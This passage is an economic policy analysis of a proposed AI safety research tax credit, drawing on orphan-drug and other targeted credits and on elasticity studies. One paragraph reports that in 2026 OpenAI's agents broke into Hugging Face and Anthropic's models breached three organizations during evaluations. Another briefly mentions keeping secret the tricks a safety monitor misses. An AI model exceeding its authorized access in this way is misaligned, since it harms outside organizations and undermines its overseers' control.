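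The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, is closer to having such people. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their models for testing. Those agreements were voluntary, and a body that depends on developers' goodwill is in an awkward position if it also has to refuse them money. Congress would need to give the center the power to decide claims and allow the IRS to share tax information with it, which US law otherwise tightly restricts. The draft federal bill that would authorize $100 million a year for the center would help with staffing but not with these legal questions.

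The UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, also tests models. It could advise HMRC if Britain adopted a safety credit, but a foreign agency could hardly decide American tax claims. It may also have a conflict of interest, because OpenAI has given money to the alignment research fund the institute set up, and the institute would be judging a donor's claims. Having separate staff run the fund and assess the claims would be a sensible precaution.

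Private auditors could do part of the work. In Norway's SkatteFUNN scheme, the national research council approves the project and the company's auditor confirms the costs afterwards. Accountants can check payroll and invoices, but they are less suited to deciding whether a monitor is safety research. A specialist company that depends on a few AI developers for its income will hesitate to disappoint them, so the government could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the cost. If a state already makes a developer hire an auditor to check its safety practices, the two audits could share some evidence, but project costs would still need their own check because a developer that follows its safety policy can still overstate them.

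The German division of labor seems the best fit. A technical body would decide whether each project was safety research, and the tax authority would check what it cost. If ten developers each submitted 40 projects a year, and a reviewer could handle 40, the technical body would need ten reviewers, who would cost $4 million a year at $400,000 each. If the average project resembled the monitor, the credits would come to about $705 million, so review would cost less than 1 percent of that. Recruiting the reviewers would be a bigger problem than the expense, since the developers would want to hire the same people.

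### What publication can and can't show

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a publication requirement, which would let other developers use the results. It would also help inspectors, because outside researchers could point out when a supposed safety paper mostly describes a better way to train coding agents. These researchers would have their own reasons to read the papers, and there would be more of them than any tax authority could afford to hire.

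Some results have to stay secret. The developer of the monitor could publish its general design and false alarm rate, but publishing the tricks that the monitor fails to catch would help people evade it. Tests of whether a model can assist with biological weapons raise the same problem more seriously, since the questions and the best answers may themselves be dangerous. The developer could give the full version to the technical body in confidence and publish a redacted one. But if developers alone decided what to redact, they could hide the parts that showed a project was really capability research.

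Publication is much weaker as evidence of cost. The paper on the monitor would look the same whether the project had cost $2 million or $9 million. Readers can't tell whether the developer honestly spent the difference on failed experiments, which papers often leave out, or charged the computing for an unrelated product to the project. They may be able to repeat the final experiment and find that it takes $300,000 of computing, but this doesn't show how much the developer spent before it knew which experiment to run. A paper also doesn't show when the work took place, so a developer could publish research it had finished before the credit existed and present it as new.

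A senior executive could sign a statement of the hours, computing and dates for each project, which would cover some of what a paper leaves out, and face personal penalties for a knowingly false statement. This would deter companies from inventing costs more than it would deter them from classifying work generously as safety research, because an executive can sincerely believe that a useful product feature is also a safety measure.

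Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard, run by an attestation body, that would show which organizations solve recognized safety problems first. He argues that developers cannot reliably fabricate this kind of prestige. He may be right about outright fabrication, but if the leaderboard used benchmarks that track capability, a developer could climb it by training a larger model. The tax authority also could not learn from a high ranking, or from a published paper, how much the developer had spent.

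## Earlier tax credits aimed at one kind of research

Governments have reserved tax credits for particular kinds of research before, most visibly in medicine. Britain ran one for vaccines and medicines against three infectious diseases. The United States has had one for rare-disease drugs since 1983, and in 2010 it offered a one-off credit to small biotechnology companies. In both American cases, health officials decided what qualified before the IRS gave any money, and a technical body might do the same for AI safety.

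### The orphan drug credit

Few companies would develop orphan drugs for profit because so few patients need them. By 1982, American regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases, according to *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006). The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for half of what they spent on clinical trials of these drugs. Arbel cites this credit in support of a tax credit for AI safety.

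Companies hardly responded at first. The 1983 act required them to show that a drug would be unprofitable, and Yin reports that the weak response was blamed on the difficulty and cost of doing so. In 1984 Congress changed the test so that a disease qualified if it affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company can still qualify with a more common disease if it shows that it doesn't expect to recover its costs (RAPS, 2017).

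The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs qualify. A company sends the agency evidence of how many people have the disease, and the FDA designates the drug as an orphan if it finds the evidence reliable. The credit covers only testing after designation, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*, so companies have a reason to apply early. Testing normally stops earning the credit once the FDA approves the drug. But EY (2018) describes an IRS ruling that the credit also covers trials the FDA requires after an accelerated approval, which the agency grants on early evidence. A safety credit could similarly cover tests of a released AI model, which the general research credit may exclude.

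In 2017 Congress halved the orphan drug credit from 50 to 25 percent, after the House had sought to abolish it and the Senate had sought to cut it to 27.5 percent (Brennan, 2017, *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*). By the formula for the user cost of research, the cut raised the cost of a qualifying trial by half, from 50 to 75 percent of its cost without a credit.

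RAPS described an earlier Senate plan that would have kept the 50 percent rate but paid it only on spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. For a company with steady spending, the credit would also have come to 25 percent of its spending. An extra dollar of spending would have earned 50 cents and then reduced later credits by a total of 25 cents, so the incentive to spend more would have been about the same too.

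Center Forward's *Orphan Drugs* (2018) puts the expected saving from halving the credit's rate at roughly $32.5 billion over ten years. If that came to $3.25 billion a year, the old credit would have cost about $6.5 billion a year. Companies had claimed $159 million in 2006, according to Rao's *R&D Tax Credits* (2011), a review for a global health institute. The credit had no cap, and its cost grew with the number and price of the trials that companies chose to run.

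The credit is also only one of the incentives for orphan drugs. The FDA gives grants for trials, advises on their design and waives its application fee, which was $1 million in 2008. It also keeps competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease for seven years after approval. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* reports that people most often call this exclusivity the most important incentive. Yin disagrees, because most orphan drugs can be patented and a patent gives broader protection. Rao concludes that combining the incentives makes it hard to tell which one worked, or whether companies needed all of them.

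### How far drug research moved

Yin studied the act by comparing diseases on either side of the 200,000 limit. He sorted 1,177 uncommon diseases, from a list a patient organization published soon after the act passed, into 1,023 rare ones, 148 that were somewhat too common to qualify, and six that crossed the limit during the study period. He then counted the new clinical trials for each disease in each year from 1981 to 1994, using a trade journal that tracks drug development. If industry conditions affected both groups alike, any extra growth in trials for the rare diseases was due to the act.

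New trials for rare diseases rose by 69 percent relative to the comparison group, according to the published version quoted by Pacific Research Institute (2017). The draft put the increase at 68 percent overall, with an effect of 182 percent in the first three years and less than half of that later. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials roughly doubled at first and then fell back. Yin suspects that companies were reviving drugs they had abandoned, which they could do only until the supply ran out. For diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, the effect started higher and shrank by only about 30 percent.

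The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the draft, but it became the main conclusion of *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008). A tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't change the revenue from the resulting drug, so it does less to encourage research on diseases with few patients. Of the 1,023 rare diseases, 61 had at least one new trial in the three years before the act took effect. Over the following eleven years 226 did, and nearly four fifths had none.

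New trials for the six diseases that outgrew the limit fell by about 30 percent after the diseases lost their orphan status. This supports the main result, but six diseases is a very small sample, and one of them was AIDS, whose research history was unusual.

Both tests measure the effect of the whole package of benefits, not just the credit. Yin also had only three years of data from before the act. He points out that if companies moved money from the comparison diseases to the rare ones, his method would exaggerate the increase, because it would count each shifted trial twice, as a gain for the rare diseases and as a loss for the comparison group.

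There is some evidence that patients benefited. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that deaths from rare diseases grew as fast as deaths from other diseases before the act, but more slowly in the five years after it. He estimated that each additional orphan drug ultimately prevented 499 deaths.

### Slicing diseases to qualify

By June 2003 the FDA had designated 1,228 orphan drugs, and Yin found that only 60 percent of them were for a disease on the original list. The rest were for "new" rare diseases, which companies had defined as subsets of more established diseases. Titan Pharmaceuticals, for example, obtained orphan status for a Parkinson's treatment called Spheramine. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have the late stages for which the company sought approval.

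Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is known as off-label use. A company can therefore test a drug on a small group of patients, collect the credit, and sell to a much larger group, though the FDA does not let it advertise the off-label uses.

Whether slicing is profitable depends on the size of the full market. Suppose each patient who takes a drug brings in $1,000 of profit before research costs, and the trials cost $100 million. Suppose also that if the company seeks approval for only 200,000 patients, it still reaches 80 percent of the others without advertising. A 50 percent credit saves the company $50 million if it slices. If 400,000 people could use the drug, slicing loses the company 40,000 customers, or $40 million, and leaves it $10 million ahead. If a million people could use it, slicing loses the company $160 million, so it does better by seeking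 approval for everyone. The break-even point is 450,000 patients. With a 25 percent credit it would be 325,000, so the 2017 cut probably reduced slicing as well as the cost of the credit.

Yin's data fit this account. Companies split up diseases just above the limit more often than diseases far above it. When the six diseases outgrew the limit, trials for qualifying parts of them rose by 285 percent, while trials for the whole diseases were falling. There were few trials, so a small change in their number produces a large percentage. Drugs for parts of common diseases also had 319 percent more prescriptions than drugs for traditional rare diseases, after adjusting for the number of patients the FDA had approved them for.

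*R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) estimates that half of the act's total effect on research was in these subdivisions. It also estimates that only 10 percent of the innovation in drugs for subdivided diseases would have happened without the act, which amounts to about 5 percent of the total effect. Subdividing diseases therefore changed what companies studied much more than it subsidized trials they would have run anyway.

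Some of that research was worthwhile because many narrow diseases are medically real. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (2017), a study of drug approvals from 2009 to 2015, points to drugs for lung cancer patients with mutations in the ALK gene. All of these drugs had orphan status. Lung cancer is common, but a drug that acts on one mutation does little for patients without it, so the subdivision reflects how the drug works. The study still suggests that Congress may need to change the act, because the act's purpose was to attract companies to diseases they would otherwise ignore.

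Critics object most to companies that obtain orphan benefits for drugs already on the market. The Christensen Institute argues that such drugs carry much less financial risk, and that exclusivity for an old drug can hold back better-targeted ones. It reports that Japan requires proof that a candidate drug works better than those already available. FDA regulations accept part of a common disease only if some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or the way it works, would make it unsuitable for the remaining patients. The lung cancer drugs would qualify under that rule, but the rule is harder to apply when the company knows more than the agency about who else the drug would help, as Yin suspects may have happened with Spheramine.

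### Britain's vaccine research relief

Britain's *Finance Act 2002* named the diseases whose vaccines and medicines qualified for tax relief, so nobody could change what qualified by redefining a disease. The relief began in April 2003 and covered tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS. Any company that spent at least £25,000 a year on such research could claim, and the government soon lowered the minimum to £10,000.

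The relief was a deduction on top of the general research relief. HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual* gives the example of a large company that spends £4 million on a malaria treatment. Besides the ordinary deduction and the general relief, it could deduct another £2 million. At the 30 percent corporation tax rate of the time, that saved it £600,000, or 15 percent of its spending. In 2008 the government reduced the extra deduction from 50 to 40 percent of spending. Corporation tax also fell, which made every deduction worth less. By 2016, when the tax rate was 20 percent, the relief was worth only 8 percent of spending.

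According to Rao, the government had expected between 10 and 50 companies to use the relief and to increase their research by £20 million to £50 million. About ten claimed it each year from 2003 to 2008, compared with more than 6,000 for the general research reliefs. Smaller companies lost access in 2012. *Vaccine research relief* (2016), a government policy paper, announced that the scheme would end for spending from April 2017 and reported that fewer than ten companies a year were still claiming. The government concluded from this that the relief had little influence on companies' research decisions, and said that direct spending was more effective and more flexible. It does not appear to have published a fuller evaluation.

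The number of claims is weak evidence for that conclusion, because few British companies worked on these diseases. Rao treats the cost of less than £5 million a year (about $9.3 million) as a sign of low take-up, since companies spent about $42 million on the three diseases in 2008. But if they had claimed for all $42 million, the relief would have cost only about $5 million to $6 million. The companies already doing this research may well have claimed for most of it. The scheme apparently failed to bring in new ones, since the number of claims did not grow.

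Rao also describes the relief as a 40 percent credit and infers that a credit for neglected diseases might have to be even higher. But the 40 percent was a deduction, worth about a tenth of the cost, so the British experience is weak evidence of what a true 40 percent credit would do. It does show that a benefit of that size can fail to end a field's neglect.

### A billion dollars for 4,606 projects

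The American credit of 2010 had a fixed budget of $1 billion. Congress included it in that year's health care law for companies with no more than 250 employees that were developing new treatments or diagnostic tests. The credit covered up to half of a company's qualifying spending in 2009 and 2010, to a maximum of $5 million. Companies without taxable profit could take the money as a grant instead. Most did, and less than $19 million went out as credits, according to Rao.

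Health officials judged the projects before the IRS awarded anything. The IRS's *Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project and HHS' Determination Process* explains that reviewers coordinated by the National Institutes of Health checked whether a project met the legal definition and had a "reasonable potential" to serve one of the law's goals. The goals were to treat an unmet medical need, reduce the cost of health care, or help cure cancer within 30 years. A product could have other uses, but its primary purpose had to be the qualifying one. Companies had 250 words for each main answer and could not include figures or tables.

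TIGTA's *IRS Met Requirements Concerning Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project Program* (2011), a report by the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, shows how quickly this happened. Companies had a month to apply, and officials had 30 days after the deadline to decide. They received 5,663 applications and approved 4,606, or 81 percent. The IRS paid the health department more than $1.5 million for its reviews, or about $265 per application. At that price, a reviewer could notice that a project was unrelated to medicine, but could hardly test whether a company had described its purpose honestly.

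Approving so many projects spread the money thinly. BIO's *Therapeutic Discovery Project*, a fact sheet from the biotechnology industry's trade association, gives the largest award for a project as $244,479 and the average as $217,108, with 78 percent of projects receiving the maximum. A company that had spent $5 million on a project and hoped for $2.5 million would have received less than 5 percent of its costs. When most projects receive the same amount, a company gains by presenting one project as two. In its guidance, the IRS warned against this and told companies not to submit the same drug several times for different diseases. The 2,923 winning companies had about 1.6 projects each, but that average doesn't show how many projects they had split.

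BIO also reports that 72 percent of the money went towards 2009 projects. The law passed in March 2010, so most of the subsidy covered spending from before the program existed. The cash may have kept some small companies alive to do more research later, as the industry argued. The Treasury inspector checked whether the IRS had followed the law, but nobody seems to have measured whether the program increased research. Philippidis's *Revival of Tax Credit Program Depends on Job Creation and Scientific Results* reports that some members of Congress tried to extend the program through 2017. The IRS closed it at the end of 2013.

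### Clear boundaries and weak markets

| | Orphan drug credit | UK vaccine relief | 2010 therapeutic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Fewer than 200,000 patients | Three named diseases | Primary purpose and "reasonable potential" |
| Who checked | FDA before the spending, IRS afterwards | HMRC, with the company's tax return | Health officials, then the IRS |
| Did research move? | Yes, mainly where there were enough patients to buy the drug | Little sign of it | Unknown |
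| Behavior at the edge | Companies sliced common diseases | No comparable pattern reported | Officials warned against splitting projects |

Britain's relief had the clearest boundary and the least apparent effect. Tuberculosis and malaria mostly affect people who cannot pay much for medicine, and the relief was probably too small to make up for that. The orphan drug credit was several times more generous, and companies could charge for the drugs. They responded strongly, partly by finding ways around the credit's boundary. If developers hardly bothered to exploit a safety credit, it might also be too small to change their research.

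### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

The orphan drug credit supports Arbel's view that a subsidy can redirect research at companies that already have plenty of money. But in the years Yin studied, the credit paid 50 percent and came with seven years of exclusivity. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes 25 percent for safety research, with no equivalent to exclusivity. Yin's 69 percent figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for AI.

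The FDA can also count patients. Estimates for rare diseases are often rough, but a company cannot change how many people have the disease. An inspector has no similar number to check when deciding whether a project is safety research. One alternative is to make developers prove that they would not have done the research without the credit, but the failed test of 1983 is a warning against this. Drug companies found a similar burden so heavy that they mostly stayed away, even though the credit would have covered half their costs.

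The orphan drug credit has a second clear boundary, because it pays only for clinical trials. The law requires a company to run trials before it can sell a drug, and each trial has a written plan, a start date and a list of patients. An AI developer's safety work mostly lacks this structure, although tests of a specific model for dangerous capabilities come fairly close. If a law required such tests before release, a credit could cover them much as the orphan drug credit covers trials. But the credit would mainly pay for tests the developer had to run anyway, unless it led the developer to build a model it would otherwise have abandoned.

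The lack of a product matters more. Let K be the cost of a project, V the value of its results to the company before tax, and c the rate of the credit. If the company must reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, the project is worth doing when

V > (1 − c) × K

A drug trial with a 50 percent credit has to earn back only half its cost, while a safety project with a 25 percent credit has to be worth three quarters of its cost to the developer. A monitor that the developer can sell to other companies might meet that threshold, as might jailbreak resistance that a bank demands before it signs a contract. A study of whether future models could deceive their overseers may be worth so little to the company paying for it that no realistic credit would make it profitable. Such studies are like drug trials for the rarest diseases, where Yin found that the credit had only a temporary effect.

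A 2009 bill, H.R. 3156, is closer to that situation than any of the three credits. It would have paid 50 percent of the cost of early research on neglected diseases such as sleeping sickness and leprosy, whose patients are mostly poor. Rao calculated that the credit and the ordinary deduction together would have covered 85 percent of the cost. A company with no prospect of sales would still have lost 15 cents of each dollar spent, and Rao expected the credit to interest mainly companies that already did such research out of goodwill. Under a 25 percent safety credit that reduces the deduction, a developer expecting nothing back would lose about 59 cents of each dollar.

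H.R. 3156 also required a company to donate a royalty-free license for its research to a foreign government or a nonprofit organization. Rao thought this made sense for charitable work but would deter companies that hoped to sell a product. The American proposal for a safety credit requires publication, which could likewise discourage developers from claiming the credit for techniques they want to keep from rivals.

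Slicing would probably be easier in AI than in medicine. A developer could describe a general project on coding accuracy as research on accuracy in hospital software, claim the credit, and use the improved model everywhere. Limits on advertising off-label uses discourage drug companies from slicing the largest diseases, but no such limit would apply to the AI model. It is as if the company in the example of the drug with a million possible patients could reach all of the other 800,000 instead of 80 percent of them. Slicing would then cost the company no sales, so it would be profitable at any market size. In Yin's model too, when off-label sales carry no cost, the credit subsidizes trials for any disease, however common.

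The FDA's rule for parts of common diseases suggests a possible defense. Under a similar rule, a project with a narrow safety purpose would qualify only if something about the work made it of little use for the developer's other products. A filter that recognizes requests for nerve agents would qualify, but the coding project would not. This rule would also exclude safety methods that improve every model a developer sells, and some of those might prevent the most harm.

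## How much extra research a credit buys

Even if every claim were honest, a safety credit would pay for some research that developers had already planned. Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the subsidy. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, describe the two measures that most studies use. The first, the user cost elasticity, is the percentage by which research spending rises when its user cost falls by 1 percent. Economists often write it with a minus sign because spending rises as the cost falls. The second is the dollars of extra research per dollar of tax the government gives up.

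### From an elasticity to dollars

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and the government introduces a 25 percent credit on all of it, which lowers the user cost by 25 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the developer's safety research rises by 25 percent, to $125 million, and the credit costs the government 25 percent of that, or $31.25 million. The government gets 80 cents of new research for each dollar of tax revenue it gives up. Only $6.25 million of the credit goes to the new research, and the other $25 million goes to inframarginal spending, the $100 million of research that the developer would have done anyway.

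If c is the rate of the credit and ε is the elasticity, the new research per dollar of tax is

ε / (1 + c × ε)

The table applies this to the same developer.

| Elasticity | New research | Cost of the credit | New research per dollar of tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5 million | $26.3 million | $0.19 |
| 0.5 | $12.5 million | $28.1 million | $0.44 |
| 1 | $25 million | $31.3 million | $0.80 |
| 2 | $50 million | $37.5 million | $1.33 |
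| 4 | $100 million | $50 million | $2.00 |

A well-chosen base would improve all of these ratios, because the government would no longer pay for the first $100 million.

The formula multiplies the elasticity by 25 percent, which is a rough method for such a large price cut. Economists often assume instead that the elasticity applies to each small step of the cut. With an elasticity of 1, the developer's own spending after the credit then stays at $100 million. Its research rises to $133 million, the credit costs $33 million, and each dollar of tax buys a dollar of extra research. With an elasticity of 0.5, each dollar buys 54 cents. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for what one more dollar of tax relief adds once a credit is in place, which gives $1 and 57 cents for the same two elasticities. These differences are small compared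 with the disagreement about the elasticity.

A credit can be worthwhile even if its ratio is below one. In the case with an elasticity of 0.5, the government gives up $28.1 million and gets $12.5 million of extra research. The remaining $15.6 million is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer's shareholders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the research benefits other people. Rao and Simcoe add that the government should consider whether it could fund the same projects directly. A grant of $28.1 million could buy more than twice as much new research as this credit, but only if officials could find projects that developers would not have paid for themselves.

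### Estimates from changes in the law

A researcher can't measure the elasticity just by checking whether companies with higher credit rates do more research, because the rate often depends on how much a company spends. Rao and Simcoe give the example of a 20 percent credit on a company's first $100 of research and nothing on the rest. A company that spends more than $100 earns no credit on its last dollar. The heaviest spenders face the highest cost for an extra dollar of research, so the credit would appear to discourage research in a simple comparison.

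One solution is to take each company's past spending and calculate how a new law would have changed its credit rate if that spending had stayed the same. Any change in the calculated rate then comes from the law. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending*, an earlier study by Nirupama Rao, did this with American tax returns from 1981 to 1991, when Congress changed the credit several times. A 10 percent fall in the user cost raised the average company's ratio of research spending to sales by about 20 percent, so the elasticity was about 2. That came to $1.95 million of new research per company for $1.08 million in lost tax revenue, or $1.80 per dollar.

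This figure may be too high. The tax data recorded a company's research as zero in any year when it didn't claim the credit, which would exaggerate the response if companies stopped claiming when the credit became less generous. Among the 1,711 companies that reported research every year, the elasticity was about 1.2, although that estimate is imprecise. Research that qualified for the credit also responded more strongly than research as a whole. That comparison uses only 203 yearly records, but it suggests that companies changed the mix of their research as well as the amount, and some of the change may have been relabelling.

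In their 2000 review, *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, Hall and van Reenen concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to roughly a dollar of extra research, but they cautioned that knowledge at the time was imperfect. Later studies have better data and methods, but their results vary more.

### Companies on either side of a limit

The most credible studies use a legal limit that separates similar companies. In 2008 Britain extended its more generous research relief from companies with fewer than 250 employees to those with fewer than 500. A company with 450 employees could now qualify, while one with 550 could not, though the two might otherwise be much alike. If their research had followed the same path before the reform and diverged afterwards, the relief would be the most likely cause. This reasoning works as long as companies can't easily get themselves under the limit.

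*Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (Guceri and Liu, 2019) used British tax returns to compare companies that gained from the reform with larger ones that didn't, before and after it took effect. It estimated an elasticity of 1.6 and about $1 of new research per dollar of forgone tax. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studied the same reform but focused on companies close to the size limit. It estimated an elasticity of 4.1, more than twice the other paper's figure. It also found that the relief raised research and patenting for up to seven years and made companies working on similar technologies more innovative.

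A third study of the reform used survey answers instead of tax records and found a much smaller effect, according to Appelt and colleagues. They point out that surveys usually don't show which companies received the relief, so a study based on them could understate the relief's effect. Relabelling might also explain part of the gap, since a company can gain from exaggerating its research on a tax return but not in a survey.

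Canada extended its most generous credit to more small private companies in 2004. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020), in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, found that the newly eligible companies increased their research spending by 17 percent compared with similar companies. The increase was larger among companies that owed no tax and received the credit as cash, which supports making a safety credit refundable. Spending on outside contractors also responded more than spending on wages. If AI developers behaved the same way, a safety credit might benefit outside testing companies before it enlarged the developers' own safety teams.

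| Study | Companies | Elasticity | New research per dollar of tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending* | US companies that claimed the credit, 1981–1991 | About 2 | $1.80 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 7,239 small Canadian companies, 2000–2007 | 0.7 to 4.6 | Not reported |
| Guceri and Liu | About 3,000 UK companies, 2002–2011 | 1.6 | About $1 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | 5,700 UK companies | 4.1 | $2.30 |
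| Appelt and colleagues | Companies in 14 countries, 2000–2021 | 1.3 (small), 1.0 (medium), 0.3 (large) | About $0.60 |

Studies that find a large effect may also be easier to publish than studies that find none, so the true average effect could be smaller than the published average.

Governments mostly set these limits to help smaller companies, so the studies that use them provide little evidence about very large ones. The Canadian study focused on companies with taxable profits between C$200,000 and C$500,000, and the British studies focused on companies near the boundary between medium-sized and large. No government seems to give a research credit to one very large technology company while refusing it to a similar one. Even if one did, there would be too few such companies on either side of the limit for a reliable comparison. Yet corporations with receipts over $250 million claim more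 than 85 percent of American research credits, according to Rao and Simcoe.

### Large companies respond less

Appelt and colleagues tried to explain why studies of individual companies find much larger effects than studies of whole countries. They matched research surveys to tax records, grouped companies by country, industry and size, and measured how each group's research changed when tax law changed. The elasticity was 1.3 among companies with 10 to 49 employees, 1.0 among those with 50 to 249, and 0.3 among larger ones, though the last figure was not statistically different from zero.

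Companies that did a lot of research relative to their size also responded less. For companies that were both large and research-intensive, the estimated effect was close to nothing, with an elasticity of about 0.2. In 2019 such companies made up only 6 percent of those doing research but accounted for more than half of all research spending. A study that weights all companies equally will therefore find a much larger average effect than one that weights them by research spending. Appelt and colleagues estimate that a dollar of tax relief produced about 60 cents of new research on average across countries. The figure ranged from 35 to 80 cents, mainly because some countries directed more of the relief to smaller companies.

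Access to money probably explains much of the difference. A bank can't easily seize a researcher's knowledge if a loan goes unpaid, so a small company may be unable to finance a good project. Tax relief provides some of the missing cash. Research buildings and machines make better collateral, and spending on these responded about equally in companies of all sizes. Groups with younger companies, which tend to have more trouble borrowing, responded more strongly.

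Large companies also took longer to adjust, and even their long-run response was not statistically different from zero. The older American tax data are a little more encouraging. In *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending*, large companies initially responded less than small ones, but only the small companies later reversed part of their response.

Official estimates depend heavily on the choice of elasticity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) calculates that the general credit lowers the user cost of research by 8.6 percent. With elasticities from 1 to 4, it concludes that the credit raises research by 8.6 to 34.3 percent. The upper end seems too optimistic, because the highest elasticities come from small and medium-sized companies, while large ones claim most of the money. If the elasticity for large companies in the OECD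 data applied to all companies, the credit would raise research by only 2.6 percent.

### Would AI developers respond like other large companies?

The largest AI developers resemble the companies that responded least, because they do a great deal of research and can raise billions of dollars from investors. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 25 percent credit on a $100 million safety budget would cost $26.3 million and buy $5 million of new research. But the main OECD analysis covered 14 countries, not including the United States, and counted a company with 300 employees as large, so applying this evidence to the largest AI developers is a big extrapolation.

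There is also good reason to expect a stronger response to a safety credit. A general credit lowers the cost of all research, but a company that already spends most of its money on research has little else to cut to fund more. Arbel argues that a safety credit would instead influence which projects get the engineers and chips. A developer could therefore expand its safety research without raising more money, although some of the increase would come from other projects.

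The American evidence that qualifying research responded more than total research fits this argument, as does drug companies' response to the orphan drug credit. Neither shows how large the effect would be for AI, where the favored research is harder to separate from the rest.

The effect would also depend on how a developer divides its resources. If each team has a budget and the company passes the credit on, a safety team with $30 million could pay for $40 million of staff and computing. If the company instead reserves a fixed share of its chips for safety, a tax saving that reaches the finance department a year later may not change that share at all. With perhaps five or ten claimants, much would depend on a few executives, and one developer doubling its safety research could outweigh the lack of response from all the others.

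For a budget forecast, an elasticity between 0.2 and 1 seems more reasonable than the estimates of 2 to 4 from smaller companies. For a credit on all safety spending, that range implies between 19 and 80 cents of new safety research per dollar of forgone tax revenue. The range is a judgment based on companies in other industries and could easily be wrong.

Smaller companies that build safety tools might respond more strongly, but only if they claimed the credit. In the OECD data, fewer than half of eligible companies used the tax relief. Take-up was about 12 percentage points higher where an innovation agency or ministry helped run the scheme, and it was not significantly lower where companies had to register their projects or get approval first. These correlations don't prove that the way a scheme is run changes take-up, but they offer some reassurance that having a technical body approve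 safety projects wouldn't deter honest companies from claiming.

### Safety work that would happen anyway

Some safety spending hardly depends on its cost. If a bank demands jailbreak resistance before it signs a contract, the developer has to do that work with or without a credit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and protect the models themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies also promised to assess severe risks from their most advanced models. The general US credit can cover research that a regulator requires, and a safety credit with the same rule would pay developers for work they already have to do by law.

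Suppose that customers demand $40 million of a developer's $100 million safety budget and the law requires another $30 million. Only the remaining $30 million responds to a 25 percent credit, and its elasticity is 1. The developer then adds $7.5 million of research and the credit costs $26.9 million, so each dollar of forgone tax buys 28 cents of research. The elasticity for the whole budget is 0.3, the same as the OECD estimate for large companies.

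Congress could exclude work that a law requires, but the exclusion would be hard to enforce. A rule may require "adequate" testing without stating how many tests are enough, and a developer could describe everything beyond the bare minimum as voluntary. Excluding work that a developer has merely promised would be less sensible, because a promise does not guarantee that the research will happen. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, reportedly never received most of the computing the company had promised it. Excluding promised work would also give developers a reason to promise less.

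Safety spending can also rise suddenly after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then announced new security and safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing riskier training for several weeks. No safety credit was in force, so none can have caused these changes.

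A tax credit can easily appear to have caused research that would have happened without it. Suppose that a 25 percent credit had begun in January 2026, and that an incident that summer had led a developer to raise its safety budget from $100 million to $180 million. The credit would have cost $45 million. An evaluation that compared only the two years would attribute the whole $80 million increase to the credit, or $1.78 of new research per dollar of lost tax revenue. That is almost exactly the American estimate for the 1980s, even though the credit in this example had no effect. A credit that covered only spending above the previous year's level would have cost less, $20 million, but it would still have gone to research that the incident had caused.

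### What a useful test would require

No study appears to have measured how AI safety research responds to a tax credit. A useful test would require developers to report their safety and capability research for two or three years before the credit begins, using the definitions in the new law. Otherwise, a jump in reported safety research in the first year might mean only that developers had started counting it more carefully.

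The test should measure staff hours and chip-hours as well as dollars, because a credit could raise researchers' pay without adding any research. Independent reviewers would also have to examine a sample of projects before and after the credit began. If the evaluation relied on the developers' own descriptions, relabelled work would look like new research.

Finding a comparison group would be harder. A lottery could give five of ten developers a 25 percent credit a year before the others. If growth in safety budgets had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points without the credit, the difference between the two groups' average growth would have a standard error of about 25 points. With an elasticity of 1, the credit would also raise growth by 25 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish its effect from chance. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would require about 40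 developers in each group, or more than 400 in each if the elasticity were 0.3.

A lottery among projects would provide more cases. If a technical body approved 400 projects a year, it could give half of them a 35 percent credit and half a 15 percent credit, and record which ones went ahead. But a developer might move engineers from a project with the low rate to one with the high rate. That move would count twice in the comparison and exaggerate the credit's effect, as may have happened in Yin's study of orphan drugs.

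The government could avoid most of the double counting by giving all of a developer's projects the same rate and changing that rate by lottery each year. But this would take several years to produce a result, and the government would have to keep each new rate secret until the year began, because a developer that knew its rate was about to rise would have a reason to delay its research.

A government could more easily run a lottery for the credit among small companies that build safety tools, if enough of them applied. The lottery could show whether a credit increases safety research at those companies, but not how the largest developers would respond, and the largest developers would probably receive most of the money.

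## What the extra research displaces

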